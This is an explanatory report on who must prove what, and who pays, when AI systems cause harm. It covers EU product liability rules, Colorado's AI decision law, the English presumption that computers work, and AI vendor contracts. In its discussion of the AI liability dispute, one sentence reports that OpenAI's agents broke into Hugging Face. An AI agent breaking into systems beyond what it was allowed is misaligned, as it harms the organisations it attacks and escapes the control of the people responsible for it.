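Some buyers have to demand evidence themselves. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and Britain is outside the EU. Rosamund Powell and Marion Oswald's *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024) proposes that British security agencies use a standard system card for AI they buy from outside suppliers. The card would cover performance, security, the supply chain, and legal and ethical questions, and contracts would oblige suppliers to provide the evidence. A supplier would find it harder to skip an awkward topic than in its own system card, because the buyer would choose the headings.

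A hospital could ask the triage firm for similar terms:

- results for each age group, with the number of patients tested
- notice before any change to the underlying model, and new test results afterwards
- permission to run its own tests and publish them
- a named person who receives reports of bad advice and has to answer them.

These clauses bind only the software firm. If the developer replaces the model without warning, the firm cannot give the hospital notice, so it needs a matching clause in its own contract with the developer. A security agency or a group of hospitals buying together might be important enough to get one, but a small firm with one rural customer probably would not. Purchasing rules that apply to every buyer can help those too small to negotiate.

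The US health department finalised a similar rule for health records software in December 2023. Since January 2025, companies that want government certification for such software have had to let users see 31 items of information about each predictive AI tool they supply, including its intended use, the uses to avoid, the data behind it, and how well it performed. This gives hospitals much more than Annex XII requires, because the rule explicitly requires information about test results and fairness.

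The rule has two large gaps. A company can comply by stating that some of the information, such as results from outside hospitals, is unavailable. It also does not have to supply the information for tools that hospitals buy from another supplier, and most US hospitals with generative AI buy such tools. In December 2025, the department proposed removing these requirements to reduce the burden on software companies. If the government drops the rule, hospitals whose contracts require the same information can still insist on it.

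## Who has to prove what after harm

Suppose an 88-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with nausea and an aching jaw. The AI triage assistant rates her as non-urgent and the nurse accepts the rating. By the time a doctor sees her four hours later, a heart attack has permanently damaged her heart. The AI Act may lead to an incident report and a fine, but it gives her no right to compensation. She would have to sue for that, and most of the evidence she needs belongs to the hospital, the software firm and the developer. A new EU directive will make this easier for people with physical injuries, but claimants still have to prove nearly everything for many other kinds of loss.

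### What a patient ordinarily has to prove

In an ordinary negligence claim, the patient must prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. An English civil court would ask whether each point was more likely true than not.

Fault is hard to prove when several parties relied on one another. The nurse followed a tool that the hospital had approved, the hospital relied on the software firm's test results, and the firm relied on the developer's model card. A court could find that all of them behaved reasonably, and the patient would get nothing. The wrong rating does not prove fault by itself, because the hospital accepted in its safety case that the assistant would underrate up to 1 in 100 emergencies. The patient would have to show that the assistant did worse than that, or that 1 in 100 was too many, and she needs results from other patients to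 show either.

A claim can fail on causation even when the fault is clear. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee*, an English case from the 1960s, a night watchman went to a casualty department after drinking tea that made him vomit. The doctor on duty told him to go home without examining him, and he died of arsenic poisoning a few hours later. The judge found the doctor negligent, but the man's widow lost because the hospital could not have treated him in time.

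Statistics can lead to the same result. Suppose 10 in 100 patients like the woman with jaw pain suffer permanent heart damage even with prompt treatment, and 18 in 100 do after a four-hour delay. The delay harmed 8 of those 18, so the chance that it caused any one patient's damage is 44%. None of the 18 could win on these figures alone. If 25 in 100 suffered the damage after the delay, the chance would be 60%, and all 25 could win, including the 10 who would have suffered it anyway.

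The patient can usually get her own medical record. But the hospital has the log of what the nurse typed, the software firm knows whether other hospitals have complained, and the developer has any tests showing that the model does badly on very old patients. Chambers' *Defective by Design* describes how this kind of imbalance has long hindered legal claims over sophisticated products.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

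*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, removes the need to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. The patient must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive covers products that reach the EU market or enter service after 8 December 2026.

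The directive counts software as a product. Lawyers disputed whether software was a product under the 1985 rules it replaces, which still apply to products already on the market. The directive also covers software that a company gives away in the course of business, but not free and open-source software from outside any commercial activity.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. The court must consider how the firm presented the product, the needs of its intended users, any ability the product has to keep learning after sale, and its reasonably foreseeable use. Foreseeable use could matter a great deal for the triage firm. Its instructions might ask for full notes, but anyone could predict that a busy nurse would type only a few words, so the instructions alone might not protect the firm.

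If the patient presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company she is suing to disclose its relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. Judges can protect trade secrets and require the company to present technical material in a form she can understand. English and American courts already order extensive disclosure, so this rule will probably make more difference in countries such as Germany, where courts order much less.

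A disclosure order covers only evidence that the defendant has. If the developer never told the software firm about poor results for very old patients, suing the firm would not reveal them. The patient would have to sue the developer too, and she may not know which company developed the system. A firm that ran few tests would also have little to disclose.

The court must presume that the product was defective if:

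- the company fails to disclose the relevant evidence
- the patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- the patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary or foreseeable use.

The AI Act's duties on testing and documentation could help her show that the product broke a safety rule, but they will not apply to high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, she would have to rely on other safety law, such as the rules for medical devices. An obvious malfunction would also be hard to show. Rating a patient without a pulse as non-urgent might count as one, but a plausible mistake about an aching jaw probably would not.

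Once the patient has established a defect, and if her injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it. Harm from late treatment is typical of a tool that underrates emergencies, so she might not have to prove causation with statistics. The firm could still use the 44% figure to rebut the presumption.

If proving a defect or causation would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, a claimant only has to show that the defect or causal link is likely. The directive's recitals mention claims that would require explaining the inner workings of an AI system. This lower standard may not help claimants much in courts that already ask only whether something is more likely than not, but it could help more in Germany, where judges ordinarily have to be convinced.

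### Component makers and modified products

The developer is also liable if a defect in its model made the triage assistant defective. A component can be a digital service that the product cannot work without, so a model running on the developer's own servers should count as one. The developer can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the assistant's design or the software firm's instructions. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour unexpectedly, so if the firm had fine-tuned this one, the two companies would probably blame each other.

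The patient would not have to wait for the companies to settle that argument. If both are liable, she can recover the whole sum from either, which can then try to recover a share from the other. The nurse's mistake in accepting the rating would not reduce what the companies owe the patient, although the patient's own fault could. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also claim against its importer or authorised representative.

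A manufacturer can normally defend itself by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. It cannot use this defence for defects caused by software updates, missing safety updates or substantial modifications within its control. If the software firm had agreed to let the developer update the model, the firm could not avoid liability for a bad update by proving that the assistant was safe at launch.

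Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The manufacturer's own knowledge doesn't matter. If other companies knew how to test a model on very old patients, the triage firm could not defend itself by saying that it had never run such tests.

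Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, takes on a manufacturer's liability. This could include a hospital that retrained the assistant without the firm's agreement. The hospital would not be liable for a defect in a part that the retraining did not affect, but it would be hard to prove that a part was unaffected, because retraining can change a language model's behaviour on almost any topic.

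### Losses and countries that the directive does not reach

Only people can claim compensation, not companies or hospitals. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data. They cannot claim for property they use only for work, or for any data they use for work, even if they also use it privately. The hospital therefore could not use the directive to recover money it wasted on a faulty assistant. A job applicant whom an AI system unfairly rejected would get nothing either. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

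Claimants have three years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and some will probably be late. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only about a third had published draft bills by June. The German parliament held a first reading of its bill in March and planned for it to take effect on the deadline, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany*. Northern Ireland also has to implement the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company and would have to use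 the old national law.

### The dispute over an AI liability law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a breach of duty had caused an AI system's harmful output. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, it could have helped people sue deployers, such as hospitals or employers, and bring discrimination claims where national law allowed them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

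On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to bring back the withdrawn AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people naturally hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force.

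The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI policy group, names the centre-right member Axel Voss among those who have spoken about gaps in the law, in an interview in Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

The phone charger is a weak comparison, because the Product Liability Directive already treats commercial AI software much like a charger when it injures someone. But Kokalari's reply does not address compensation, because the AI Act can lead to a fine but does not compensate the patient. The dispute is about harm that neither law compensates, such as discrimination, lost money and damage to other companies. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and Hugging Face could not claim under the Product Liability Directive because it is a company. It would be reasonable to see how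 courts apply the new directive before adding another law for physical injuries, but waiting will not help people whose losses the directive excludes.

### Colorado's division of fault

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates the use of AI in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and other important services. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, replacing a 2024 law that the state never implemented. The new law exempts most health care providers in Colorado and medical devices that the FDA oversees, so most of its duties would not apply to the triage assistant. Software that ranks job applicants is a better example.

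From January, the developer of that software must give the employer:

- the intended uses, and the known harmful or inappropriate ones
- the categories of training data, as far as the developer knows them
- the known limitations, including when nobody should use the software
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review
- the information the employer needs for its own notices to applicants.

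Like the AI Act's minimum list for general-purpose models, this does not include test results. The developer must disclose the limitations it knows about but does not have to look for any.

The developer must also notify the employer of updates likely to materially affect the software's outputs or performance, including changes to the model's parameters or default settings. That would cover replacing an underlying model, which customers may otherwise never hear about. However, the developer only has to give notice "within a reasonable time", which could be after the change.

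If the software materially influenced a rejection, the employer must explain the software's role to the applicant within 30 days. The applicant can then ask for its name, version and developer, which would help identify whom to sue and which test results to request. But only the attorney general can enforce these duties, so an applicant cannot sue simply because the developer failed to hand over a document. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking enforcement action.

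An applicant can sue for discrimination under existing Colorado law, and the new law does not remove the burden of proving it. The court must divide fault between the developer and the employer. If the applicant wins $100,000 and the court attributes 30% of the fault to a developer that has gone bankrupt and 70% to the employer, the applicant may get only $70,000, unless existing law makes the employer liable for the rest. An injured patient in the EU could recover the full sum from either company.

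The developer is liable only if the employer used the software in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to in a contract. The developer's description of the intended use therefore helps limit its liability. If a developer sells software only for ranking warehouse applicants and an employer uses it to choose managers, the developer is not liable for any resulting discrimination, but the employer is still liable for its own decisions.

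This could encourage developers to describe their products more precisely. A narrow description tells an employer which uses the developer vouches for, much as a safety contract would. The law also counts advertisements, which makes it less effective for a developer to write a narrow description while its sales staff promote wider use. A weaker provision exempts a component maker that does not actually know its component is part of a system for these decisions, which gives the developer of a general-purpose model a reason not to ask what its customers are building.

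The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January. The US Chamber of Commerce, commenting on a draft dated 6 October, expects the final version only shortly before the law takes effect (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Under the draft, software would be presumed to have influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed its output and that output concerned the applicant and was consistent with the outcome.

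The Chamber objects that the presumption would apply even when a recruiter independently reached the same conclusion as the software. This is a fair point, since good software will often agree with a careful recruiter. But the employer could rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review, and nobody else is likely to have that evidence. The draft would also presume that employers know where their suppliers obtained applicants' data. The Chamber calls this infeasible, but the presumption would give employers a strong reason to ask their suppliers.

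Enforcement of Colorado's law may start later than the law's effective date. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the state has suspended enforcement since xAI challenged the earlier law in court. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* still gives 1 January 2027 as the date the law takes effect.

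### The English presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Prosecutors who relied on a computer record used to have to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered this rule impractical, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. Now the defendant has to point to some evidence of a fault before the prosecutor has to prove that the computer was reliable.

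The Post Office scandal showed the harm that unreliable computer evidence can cause. Horizon, Fujitsu's accounting system, reported that money was missing from many post office branches. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches, about 700 of them in prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself. In 2019 a High Court judge found that errors in Horizon could create false shortfalls. Parliament overturned hundreds of the convictions in 2024.

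A system can be right nearly all the time and still be wrong in many of the cases that reach court. Suppose an accounting system serves 12,000 branches and wrongly reports a shortfall in 1 of every 10,000 monthly accounts, or about 14 a year. If staff stole money in another 14 cases a year, half of the reported shortfalls would be false, even though the system got 99.99% of accounts right. A court would be making a serious mistake if it presumed that a reported shortfall was real because the system usually worked.

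The convictions had other causes besides the presumption. The Post Office had a duty to disclose evidence that could help the defence. In 2021 the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's problems properly or disclose them. Many defendants also pleaded guilty. But a rule that requires defendants to find signs of a fault gives them little protection when the prosecutor and its supplier hold the error records.

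In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption in criminal cases. It suggested leaving out material that a device merely captures, such as text messages and photographs. The presumption was still in force when the consultation closed in April 2025.

The presumption could also affect patients in civil claims, which the ministry did not ask about. A hospital might use the triage assistant's log to argue that the nurse entered the right symptoms. A patient who thought the log was wrong would need some evidence of a fault in software she had never seen.

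| Claim or prosecution | Who must prove what | Who holds most of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The patient proves carelessness, injury and causation | The hospital, software firm and developer |
| Product Liability Directive | The patient proves a defect, damage and causation, with help from presumptions; the company proves any defence | The software firm and developer |
| Discrimination in Colorado | The applicant proves discrimination under existing law; the court then divides the fault | The employer and developer |
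| English prosecution based on computer records | The defendant points to evidence of a fault; the prosecutor must then prove that the computer was reliable | The prosecutor and the system's supplier |

### Disclaimers, caps and indemnities

Whoever compensates the patient may try to recover the money from another company, and whether this is possible often depends on contracts. Lilian Edwards and colleagues studied the terms of a sample of generative AI companies in early 2023 for *Private Ordering and Generative AI*. They found that the companies tried to present themselves as neutral intermediaries, like search engines or social networks, although their models generate the content. The terms usually left users responsible if that content infringed copyright. This pilot study focused on copyright and data protection, so it provides little evidence about contracts for medical products.

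*Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, a 2025 article from Stanford Law School, cites figures from TermScout, a company that analyses contracts. They show that 88% of AI suppliers capped their liability, compared with 81% of online software suppliers in general. Only 17% of the AI suppliers promised to comply with all applicable laws, compared with 36% of the wider group. AI suppliers are therefore not unusual in capping their liability, but they seem less willing to promise legal compliance.

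Some suppliers also offer indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses from certain claims. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have offered many business customers indemnities against copyright claims. These are valuable to a publisher, but they would not cover an injured patient's claim against a hospital.

Contracts matter even more for losses that product liability law does not cover. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses caused by an AI agent, and the new directive would not change this because these losses are purely financial.

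Under the Colorado law, an indemnity clause cannot make a developer or an employer pay for discrimination that resulted from the other's conduct, although both can buy insurance. The law makes an exception for a developer that supplied the required documents and whose customer used the software outside its intended use.

Under the Product Liability Directive, a contract cannot reduce what a company owes the injured patient, but it can affect how the companies share the cost. Suppose a court orders the triage firm to pay €1 million for an error that came entirely from the developer's model. If the contract caps the developer's liability at €50,000 and the cap is valid under national law, the triage firm pays the other €950,000, even though only the developer can fix the model.
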